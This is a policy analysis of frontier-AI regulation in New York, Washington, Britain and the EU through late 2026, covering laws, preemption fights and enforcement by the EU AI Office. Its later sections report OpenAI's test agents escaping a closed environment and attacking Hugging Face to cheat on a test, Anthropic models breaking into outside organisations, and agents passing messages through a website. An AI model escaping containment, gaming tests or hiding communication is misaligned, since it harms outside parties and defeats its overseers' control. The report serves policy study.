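New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, in June 2025. Assemblymember Alex Bores, a Democrat, and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored it. The bill banned the release of models that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm" and covered any developer that had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on training compute, whatever its revenue (Transformer's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*).

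Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing almost all of the act's text with that of SB 53. Gounardes said New York could lead on safety or "cave to the pressure of the same Big Tech and VC bullies" who wanted to stop state AI laws, Fox News reported. Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025, after the sponsors agreed to rewrite it. According to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), the sponsors won back the 72-hour deadline for incident reports, a requirement to describe safety measures in detail, and a new oversight office. Bores said this proved SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety".

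| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE as passed (June 2025) | RAISE as amended (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Over 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Over $100 million in training compute | Over 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No | Yes | No |
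| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Stolen parameters reportable without injury | Yes, if the theft raises the risk of critical harm | No | Yes | No |
| Maximum fine | 10%, then 30% of compute cost | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The San Francisco Public Press, which investigated the lobbying in both states, calculates that the provisions New York borrowed match California's text by about 95 percent, and it calls the two laws nearly indistinguishable in effect. That understates what the sponsors gained. The law firm DWT notes in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) that New York's office can write binding rules, which no California agency has broad power to do, and that large developers must pay for the office. But the newspaper is right about the bill's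 core, because the 72-hour deadline is much less useful when most incidents count only after someone has been hurt.

Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others, campaigned against the act and against Bores, who was running for Congress. Another group backed by Andreessen Horowitz spent over $100,000 on digital advertisements. Gounardes said he "felt a lot of pressure" from venture capitalists during the negotiations. Hochul gave a different reason for the changes, saying that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Matching California's law also saves companies from preparing two sets of documents, but this did not require New York to give up the release ban, since a developer can use the same safety tests in both states.

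The revenue test is an odd result for a campaign about competitiveness, because the amended law can place heavier duties on an established American company than on a Chinese challenger with an equally capable model. City & State notes that the original test would have covered well-funded start-ups and Chinese developers, which often have lower revenue.

Developers must register with the state by 1 January 2027, when the law takes effect, and New York opened the registration portal on 10 November 2026 (Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026)). The oversight office hired its first full-time employee only in September. Hochul said then that the state might also require an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026)), roughly the shutdown capability in SB 1047.

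### Attempts in Washington to override the states

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years. Supporters of the ban warned that without it the United States would lose an arms race to China. In the Senate, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, argued that 50 different sets of rules would slow American companies. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a shorter ban with him, then turned against it. She said Congress should not stop states from protecting children and artists until it had passed protections of its own. Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington, defended state consumer protection laws. The New York State Senate published a similar objection, which called the ban "abdication".

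The Senate removed the ban on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. Senators agreed less than the margin suggests, because even Cruz voted for removal once the compromise collapsed. Blackburn's concern was also who should protect the public while Congress did nothing, so a senator could agree with her and still want a light federal law.

President Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order in December 2025 that directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". DWT expected the California and New York laws to be prime targets. Such an order does not cancel a state law by itself, since the agencies still have to persuade a court. The privacy group EPIC has opposed each of these federal moves, arguing that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President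 or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)).

In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made a more serious offer. Their draft Great American AI Act would suspend state laws on AI development for three years but require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind (Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026)). The audits would have given the whole country the outside check that California's lawmakers had dropped. House Democrats still rejected the draft within hours, and a safety group said it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI" (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)).

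At the end of October 2026 there was still no comprehensive federal law, and a court fight over Colorado's AI law had become the test case for the administration's campaign (Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*). Illinois had by then joined California and New York in regulating the most advanced models. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that favours free markets, calls compulsory transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the Democrats' victory in the November elections to leave the differing state laws in place but improve the chances of a federal standard.

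### The argument from a race

In the United States, whose companies lead, the case for lighter rules is that a rival might overtake them, whereas in Europe it was that a domestic company might never catch up. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that each month gained by moving faster adds more to national security than oversight could by reducing risk. OpenAI told the US government in March 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030".

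A small game with invented numbers shows why the argument is persuasive. Two countries, A and B, compete for an advantage worth 10 points. If they move at the same speed, each gets 5. If only one cuts its safety work, it moves faster and gets 9, and the other gets 1. Each country that cuts also adds a 10 percent chance of a disaster in which each country would lose 30 points, an expected loss of 3 points each.

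| | B keeps its safety work | B cuts it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its safety work** | A: 5, B: 5 | A: 1 − 3 = −2, B: 9 − 3 = 6 |
| **A cuts it** | A: 9 − 3 = 6, B: 1 − 3 = −2 | A: 5 − 6 = −1, B: 5 − 6 = −1 |

If B keeps its safety work, A does better by cutting its own (6 instead of 5). If B cuts, A still does better by cutting (−1 instead of −2). B faces the same choice, so both cut and end up with −1, although each would have had 5 if both had kept their safety work. Because they speed up together, neither gains a lead, and the only net effect is more danger.

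When both companies are American, a law that forbids both to cut safety solves the problem. People who want lighter rules reply that no American law controls what China does at home. If China will cut safety anyway, the United States can only choose between a payoff of −2 if it doesn't cut and −1 if it does.

The result changes if cutting safety work wins a lead of only 1 point, so that the faster side gets 6 and the slower one 4. A country that cuts alone then ends up with 6 − 3 = 3, less than the 5 it had. If the other side cuts, a country still does better by keeping the safety work (1 instead of −1). The estimated direct costs for Europe were at most a few percent of a model's cost, and the tests in the code of practice take about a month. Skipping them would therefore probably win only a small lead, unless a rule also brings long legal delays.

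**Both countries also have reason to keep their safety work if an accident mainly hurts the careless side.** Suppose each cut takes 6 points from the country that makes it and none from the other. Cutting alone then brings 9 − 6 = 3 points, and both countries again do better by keeping their safety work. A company that loses customers because its model is faulty is in roughly this position. An epidemic that began with a model's help would cross borders, so the original game fits that danger better.

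The game also assumes that a lead lasts. Abiri argues that it does not, because the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in 13 months. More recent estimates support this. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), put the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best public closed models. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

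Abiri is less convincing when he says that investment flows towards regulated markets, since American AI start-ups raise far more than European ones. He also credits environmental standards with creating the carmakers Tesla and BYD, which leaves out many other causes, including subsidies. His point about security is stronger, because a model that the United States releases without safeguards can also help its enemies.

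*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to quantify the trade-off. In the model, a laboratory spends 50 percent of its compute on making models more capable, 5 percent on safety research and 45 percent on customers, and reaches AI better than the top human experts in 18 months. The model assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe on that path. Moving compute from customers to safety, mostly early on, lowers the chance to 51 percent without delaying any new capability, but customers lose services worth about two months' use. If the initial risk is 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent. These results depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts, but they show that extra safety work can reduce revenue and adoption without making a country lose its lead.

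Taking the compute from capability research slows the laboratory slightly. In Gan's scenario, the pace of research rises with the square root of its compute. Doubling the safety share to 10 percent by cutting research's share from 50 to 45 percent reduces the pace to √(45/50), or about 95 percent, of what it was. With compute growing as the model assumes, the final date is delayed by roughly 18 days.

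Supporters of lighter rules can reasonably reply that the rival in these models is only a deadline and does not react. If AI soon does most AI research, a lead of a few months could grow instead of fading, and the country that loses it could have to live with whatever a less careful rival builds. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2026), whom Gan cites, show that faster development can lower the total risk when staying at the current level of technology is dangerous.

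This is a strong reason to avoid delays of a year but a weak reason to drop a month of testing. It also supports the safety duty to protect a model's parameters from theft, because a rival that steals them gets the lead without doing the research. SB 1047 would have required developers to have this protection in place before they began training.

### Company leaders ask for binding rules

During 2026 many people inside the leading companies came to want slower AI development. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government, in an open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*, to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported him.

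Agreeing on a law was harder. On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already in Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Anthropic's bill would not have required evaluators to have a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

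Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) goes further, calling for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the laboratories, and government power to block risky training. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause, but the power to block training goes beyond SB 1047, which restricted the use and release of a dangerous model. Anthropic had wanted to soften that bill in 2024.

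David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He meant that an industry was shaping the rules for its own benefit. His suspicion is reasonable because established companies can afford evaluators more easily than new companies can, and Anthropic had drafted a bill about itself. The leaked text supports him better than the November plan does. A waiting period would hurt the companies with the strongest models most, because they have the most to gain from using those models in research.

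Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. One company pausing does little while its rivals continue, which is a good argument for a rule that covers all of them.

Among OpenAI's leaders, Altman supported a slowdown while Brockman financed the campaign against New York's law. Both positions are consistent with wanting a single federal or international rule instead of many state ones. But without a federal law, defeating a state law leaves no binding rule.

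### Britain waits for an international agreement

Britain chose early to regulate "the use of AI rather than the technology itself", as a 2022 government paper put it. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces how ChatGPT unsettled that policy. In 2023 the government set up an AI Safety Institute and hosted the first international AI safety summit, but it passed no law on the most advanced models. Labour promised one before it took office in 2024 and had not delivered it by mid-2025. Ritchie and colleagues recommend a flexible regulator that would apply broad principles to the development of these models.

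A parliamentary committee called for an AI bill in September 2026. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and said humans must always stay in control. He plans to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. He indicated that these principles should come before a British bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026).

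Burnham's order of priorities has some logic. Ritchie and colleagues note that Britain has neither the EU's market nor America's direct influence over the companies. Only an agreement that includes China could change how the two leading countries compete. But agreed principles would do so only if each side could check that the other was following them, and such a compact could take years.

A modest British law would cost the industry little. Google DeepMind, the country's best-known developer, already has to meet the EU's duties for models that Google sells there. The law would mainly help the government's testers, now called the AI Security Institute. They have some of the strongest evidence on what new models can do, but no British law on advanced models requires a developer to give them access to its models.

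## July 2025 to December 2026: calls for delay, the amended law and the first enforcement

On 3 July 2025, a month before the duties for general-purpose models began to apply, the leaders of more than 40 European companies asked the Commission in an open letter to delay the AI Act's two main remaining sets of duties by two years. Mistral signed the letter, as did the aircraft maker Airbus and ASML, a Dutch company whose machines make advanced chips. The delay would have moved the duties for general-purpose models from August 2025 to August 2027, and those for high-risk uses from August 2026 to August 2028. The signatories wanted the Commission to use the time to simplify rules they found unclear and overlapping.

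The Commission refused the request for a two-year delay the day after it was made. Those who made it had reason to complain about the lack of clarity, because the code of practice was already two months late. But the code appeared a week after the request, and providers then had another year before the Commission could fine them, so the delay would have lasted much longer than the problem. It would also have let OpenAI sell GPT-6 Astra, despite its hacking ability, without any safety duty under the Act.

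Mario Draghi called for a narrower pause. In a speech on 16 September 2025, a year after his report on European competitiveness, he said the rules for high-risk uses, in areas such as critical infrastructure and health, should be "paused until we better understand the drawbacks". He did not ask for a pause in the duties for general-purpose models, including those on systemic risk, and he said the code of practice had helped clarify who was responsible for what.

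### The Digital Omnibus

The Commission soon accepted Draghi's half of the request, a delay to the high-risk duties. On 19 November 2025 it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws, including the AI Act. On its help pages for the Act, the Commission gives late standards as the main reason for the delay. Companies had no agreed technical rules showing them how to meet the high-risk duties. Under the proposal, those duties would apply some time after the Commission confirmed that standards were ready, with a maximum delay of 16 months.

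Parliament wanted fixed dates instead. It adopted its negotiating position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99*. A fixed date helps a maker of recruitment software plan, but if the standards are late again, the company will have to prepare to comply without them in 2027, as it did in 2025.

The final dates are in 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a Chinese news report on the start of enforcement:

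| Rules | Original date | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | When standards are ready, by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | When standards are ready, by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | Six months' grace | 2 December 2026 |
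| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | No change | No change |
| Fines for providers of those models | 2 August 2026 | No change | No change |

Negotiators argued most about industrial products. The centre-right in Parliament, backed by the German government, wanted machinery and medical devices to follow the laws for their own sectors instead of the AI Act. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz called EU rules a "corset" on industrial AI. Several governments and the centre-left objected, and the trilogue ended without a deal in spring 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*.

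Merz's coalition partners, the Social Democrats, opposed the change. The day before that trilogue, their members of the German parliament wrote to their European colleagues under the heading "VERY URGENT!" and asked them to oppose it too. They warned of inconsistent rules and gaps in protection. Like Merz, they claimed to be defending European industry, saying the change would help foreign companies more than European ones. Their claim is plausible for a company that sells AI for several kinds of product, since it would have to follow different AI rules in each sector, though a company that makes only lathes would probably prefer Merz's plan.

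The negotiators reached a provisional agreement in May, and the law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk duties would have begun to apply. The law sets a date for AI in regulated products, so the centre-right cannot have removed all such products from the Act.

The law also added a ban on AI systems that generate sexually explicit images of people without their consent or material showing child sexual abuse. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. Lawmakers set the grace period for marking AI-generated content at four months instead of the six the Commission had proposed.

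### Did the amendment weaken any duty for general-purpose models?

The Omnibus seems not to have changed the duties in Articles 53 and 55. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, examined the text as it stood in May and found that the powers over model providers, and the date those powers would begin, were unchanged. The powers began on time.

Model developers gained a little from the delay in requiring machine-readable marks, because some also provide systems that generate text and images, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. But the duty to mark content is a transparency rule, unrelated to testing models for dangerous capabilities.

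The amendment may have weakened the systemic-risk rules indirectly by giving the AI Office more work. The office now supervises AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, such as ChatGPT, and systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. Central supervision makes sense for ChatGPT, since the same engineers can answer questions about the model and the product. National authorities still supervise Tandem Health's medical scribe because it runs on another company's model. Christoph warns that the extra work worsens the AI Office's staff shortage.

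### Why high-risk uses got a delay and the largest models did not

The Commission's reason for delay, a lack of standards, did not apply to the largest models. Their providers had the code of practice to follow by July 2025, and nearly all the leading developers had signed it, while makers of CV-sorting programs had nothing similar.

The duties for models had been in force for three months when the Commission proposed the Omnibus. A delay would have suspended duties that OpenAI and Google had promised to meet.

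High-risk uses also lacked enforcers. National authorities supervise most of these uses, but by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which national body would be the single point of contact. The AI Office, by contrast, already existed and had been talking to model providers for a year.

Politics probably mattered as well. The high-risk rules affect thousands of companies across all member states, including the German machine makers whom Merz wanted to help, while the systemic-risk rules affect only a handful of developers, most of them American. Few European ministers had a reason to defend OpenAI. The French developer Mistral was an exception, but it had signed the code by then.

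News in the spring of 2026 made it even harder to argue for weaker rules on models. Anthropic had decided not to release its Mythos model generally because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Parliament's internal market committee invited the company to a hearing on Mythos around the time of the failed trilogue.

The Omnibus therefore gave relief to companies that build on models but did not exempt the companies that make the largest ones. If Tandem's scribe belongs to the high-risk class of medical devices, Tandem has until August 2028 to meet the AI Act's duties for it. But a job applicant rejected by biased software has to wait 16 months longer for the Act's protection, and a software company that prepared early has spent money that its competitors could put off spending.

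### What the AI Office can do since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties for general-purpose models, which it exercises through the AI Office. If the office suspects that a provider has underestimated how much its model helps hackers, it can demand documents under Article 91, such as the test results behind the provider's risk rating.

If the documents are not enough to answer the question, the office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. The provider must then give access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means (Article 92). A warning from the panel of independent scientists can also lead to an evaluation.

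If the tests confirm the suspicion, the Commission can require the provider to comply with the Act or reduce the risk. In the most serious cases, it can require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93). Withdrawal would achieve little for a model that people have already downloaded, such as Mistral's Large 4.

The Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before it demands access or measures. If the provider offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the case. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, in which companies can end an investigation by promising to change their behaviour. A binding promise could put a safeguard in place much faster than a court case, as long as it is specific enough for the Commission to check.

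The maximum fine, 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, would be more than €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet. Christoph gives a lower limit, 1 percent or €7.5 million, for a provider that withholds information or refuses access. This appears to be a mistake, because Article 101 sets the same 3 percent limit for those offences. The difference matters because a provider with something to hide might accept a small fine to keep it secret.

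The limit is lower than under the EU's data-protection law (4 percent) or the Digital Services Act (6 percent). But the Commission imposes these fines itself, without relying on 27 national authorities.

Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, advises providers to work out which of their models the rules already cover and record their reasons. The extra time probably does little harm to safety, because developers replace their best models within months and few models from before August 2025 are still among the most capable.

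The AI Office plans to rely on technical discussions with providers before it turns to fines. In answers to providers' questions, summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103*, it said that these discussions had been its main tool and that it would use formal powers where they were not enough. This approach suits a field in which the Office and providers are still learning how to test models, but outsiders cannot tell whether the discussions are useful.

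### A safety unit of about 38 people

Reports differ slightly on the size of the safety unit. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives the figure as 36 people. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports a Commission official's statement that the AI Office had 145 staff, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance.

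The Commission also proposed 38 additional posts, the same number as in the existing safety team. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, describes them as a team that the EU was already adding. Soares reports more precisely that the posts depended on the EU's 2027 budget, so the office could not count on them when enforcement began.

A rough calculation shows what 38 people can do. The Future Society's 2023 estimate assumed that a developer needs five people for four months to evaluate a model at the compute threshold, which is 20 months of one person's work. The safety team has:

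38 × 12 = 456 person-months a year

That is enough for about 22 such evaluations if the team does nothing else. But it also has to read providers' reports, follow up incidents and answer questions. If it spends a quarter of its time on evaluations, it can do five or six a year.

Five or six is too few to check every model above the threshold, but it might cover the newest model from each leading developer. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research organisation, therefore wants the office to focus on the few providers with the most capable models. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The office can also call on a panel of 60 independent scientists and a new lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency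 requirements* (2026).

The AI Office has opened a confidential channel for people who work with providers, and another through which a company like Tandem can report its model supplier. A tip that a provider skipped a test could save the team from having to repeat the test to find out.

Pressure from the United States may matter as much as staff numbers. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million under a different law, the Digital Markets Act. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Before enforcement began, SaferAI and other organisations wrote to Ursula von der Leyen and Henna Virkkunen, asking them to use the new powers "with confidence and resolve". Touzet expected the first three to six months to shape enforcement for years.

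### The Hugging Face incident

The first serious case came before the enforcement powers took effect. On 16 July 2026 the model-hosting company Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent (a model that carries out a task by itself, step by step) had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said the intruders were its own agents, which ran on its GPT-5.6 Sol model and a powerful unreleased model (Arnold and Llerena, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026). OpenAI had been testing the agents in a closed environment, and they escaped and attacked Hugging Face to cheat on the test.

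Ten days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic said that its models had also broken into three outside organisations during testing.

These incidents are strong evidence against the claim France, Germany and Italy made in 2023 that the risk lies in applications rather than in the models. OpenAI's agents harmed another company during a test, before anyone had built a product on the unreleased model. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards, which limits the comparison with everyday use. But developers have to reduce safeguards to find out what a model can do, so this danger will return with every new model.

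The European DIGITAL SME Alliance was unhappy with the EU's reaction. It told Soares that "Europe's response to it has been silence".

### Does the Act cover a model that nobody can buy?

The AI Act may not apply to what happened. Under Article 2(8), it generally does not cover "any research, testing or development activity" before a model is on the market. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, adds that the definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before release. On this view, a laboratory has no duties under the Act for a model it never sells, however dangerous it is.

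Article 55, however, requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its release and use. The European Commission had already said in March 2025, more than a year before the incident, that some duties concern the development phase of models *intended for* the market.

The articles can be reconciled in two ways. The Commission reads Article 55 as a specific exception to the general exemption in Article 2(8), so a provider must control a model's risks during testing if it intends to sell the model later. A provider could answer that Article 55 binds it only once the model is on the market. From that point it would have to deal with any faults that arose during development, such as a hidden weakness in the training data, but it would not have broken the law before the model's release.

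The Commission's reading is better. Providers often have to notify the Commission of a model before they train it, which would make little sense if they had no duties until release. A loss of control can also happen before release, as it did with OpenAI's agents. But a court might hesitate to approve a large fine that depends on a disputed exception, and *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents at all.

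The answer also depends on the model:

| Model being tested | Do the systemic-risk rules apply? |
|---|---|
| Already on the EU market | Very probably, although the provider could argue that the test itself is exempt |
| Unreleased, but intended for the EU market | Yes in the Commission's view; a provider may dispute it |
| For research only | Probably not, unless the company also uses it in its own work or services |

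The first row seems to fit GPT-5.6 Sol, which was OpenAI's flagship model at the time. But according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was an internal research model that it never released. That model probably belongs in the last row.

The exception in the last row comes from Recital 97 of the Act. If a company builds a model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model usually counts as on the market. Purely internal use is exempt, but not for models with systemic risk. OpenAI might therefore have duties for an unreleased model that its engineers use every day to write the company's software. If they only ran experiments on it, the recital would give the Commission little support.

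This gap gives developers a bad incentive, because a company can stay outside the Act by keeping its most dangerous model in the laboratory, even though the model could still escape and attack other companies. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. That is probably true of models meant for sale, but the AI Office might have to rely on a provider's goodwill to evaluate models the provider plans to keep in-house.

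### Complaints from Parliament, and what providers must report

Brando Benifei, the former rapporteur, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face incident from a company's blog post, and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. Axel Voss, the German Christian Democrat, also thought enforcement was too weak, so the criticism did not come only from the left.

Benifei's complaint needs some qualification, because OpenAI did report the incident to the AI Office under the AI Act, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. It is less clear whether the report arrived before the blog post. Even if it did, members of Parliament may well have first learned of the incident from the blog post, because incident reports to the AI Office are not public.

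OpenAI was more selective about reporting its other incidents. In September 2026 independent researchers revealed that its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software library, in May. The researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had done harmless tasks and collected public information, and that it could not confirm the rest. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the company had not filed a formal report.

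In another case, OpenAI's agents used a German-language website to exchange messages. Euractiv reported on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported this incident either. The Next Web, however, cites the Commission as saying that the company had filed a report. Both accounts can be right if OpenAI filed the report after Euractiv's article appeared.

The law causes some of this confusion. The Act is vague about how serious an incident must be before a provider has to report it, and the deadlines in the code of practice depend on the kind of harm. As The Next Web points out, if an agent behaves in a way nobody intended but causes no measurable harm, it is unclear whether any of those deadlines applies. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

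A regulator needs to hear about near misses because they can reveal a fault before it hurts anyone. The RubyGems case happened in May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. If the AI Office had known about it at the time, it could at least have asked how OpenAI was containing its agents. But a duty to report every odd action by an agent would overwhelm a team of 38 with trivial cases. A narrower rule could require a report whenever a model leaves its test environment or enters another organisation's systems without permission, whether or not it does damage. This rule would have covered the Hugging Face and Anthropic incidents. Whether it covered the RubyGems case would depend on whether the researchers or OpenAI were right.

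### The first formal requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after gaining its powers, almost certainly on 24 August 2026. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, gives that date. Huxiu says that Virkkunen confirmed the requests on 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already published her confirmation on 26 August and said that the Commission had acted "this week".

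Virkkunen told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had received safety questions. The Commission wanted to know:

- how they protect their models, including the physical infrastructure, against theft by people or by AI;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders;
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

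All of these questions concern duties under Article 55. In 2023, few lawmakers can have expected a regulator to ask the first one, about theft by an AI.

The Commission sent the safety questions to only some providers because, Virkkunen said, it had already been in close contact with others. It sent questions about copyright to a much larger group of over 30 companies that had not published the compulsory summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions about copyright. Euractiv's account distinguishes between the two groups, while Huxiu gives the impression that all these companies received requests about systemic risk.

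More companies therefore received questions about copyright than about safety. The copyright duties apply to every provider of a general-purpose model, and spotting a missing summary takes far less work than judging whether a laboratory's security would stop a skilled thief, so the difference does not mean that the Commission cares more about copyright.

A provider that does not answer can expect a second request and then a fine. Mätzler found the first requests more demanding than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested. He had found the office very cooperative before August, and thought it now expected companies to have their documents ready.

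Virkkunen gave more details in October at a conference in Dublin. The AI Office had asked about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). That article summarises Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), which named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients and linked the requests to their models' attacks on outside organisations. The AI Office had found the documents the two companies had volunteered insufficient. The requests are probably the August ones, since they cover the same subjects.

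As of early December, the Commission does not seem to have announced a fine, an order to change a model or a formal finding against any provider. Four months is not long by the Commission's usual standards. Christoph notes that it opened proceedings against X within months of gaining its powers under the Digital Services Act, but that none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. Outsiders cannot yet tell whether the answers lead to better security at the laboratories, which is the more useful test for the AI Office.

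### Proposals in December 2026

Most of the proposals to strengthen the systemic-risk rules concern gaps that the summer's incidents exposed. Arnold and Llerena want better requirements for sharing incident information. Huxiu expects regulators to create a "quasi-provider" category for developers, who would have duties during training and testing even if they never release the model. It notes that the Illinois law on advanced models already mentions development as well as deployment, although the main disclosure duties in American state laws still begin with deployment.

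Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain argues in the Future of Life Institute's newsletter for combining Britain's technical skill with the EU's legal powers. Britain's AI Security Institute published its tests of Mythos within six days, but it depended on Anthropic's cooperation. The AI Office has a legal basis for demanding access, at least if the provider plans to sell the model in the EU, but it has fewer people who could run such tests.

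The pressure to relax the Act further comes mainly from industries that use AI. Merz and his allies still have reason to seek an exemption for industrial products, because the Omnibus only postponed the duties that apply to them. The dispute could easily return before August 2028. The American government would like lighter rules for its own developers, but its complaints concern EU digital law in general.

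The Commission could make some of these changes without a new law. It could publish guidance on which incidents providers must report and on when its rules apply to unreleased models, which it had promised in March 2025 to clarify. It could also encourage an update of the code of practice. A duty for models that a company never intends to release would probably require amending Article 2(8).

An amendment to close the gap for unreleased models need not take as long as the original Act. The Omnibus took just over eight months from proposal to entry into force. But once the Commission proposes an amendment, Parliament and the Council can propose their own changes, and some of their members want weaker rules. Supporters of stricter duties would have to decide whether closing the gap is worth the risk of weakening the Act.
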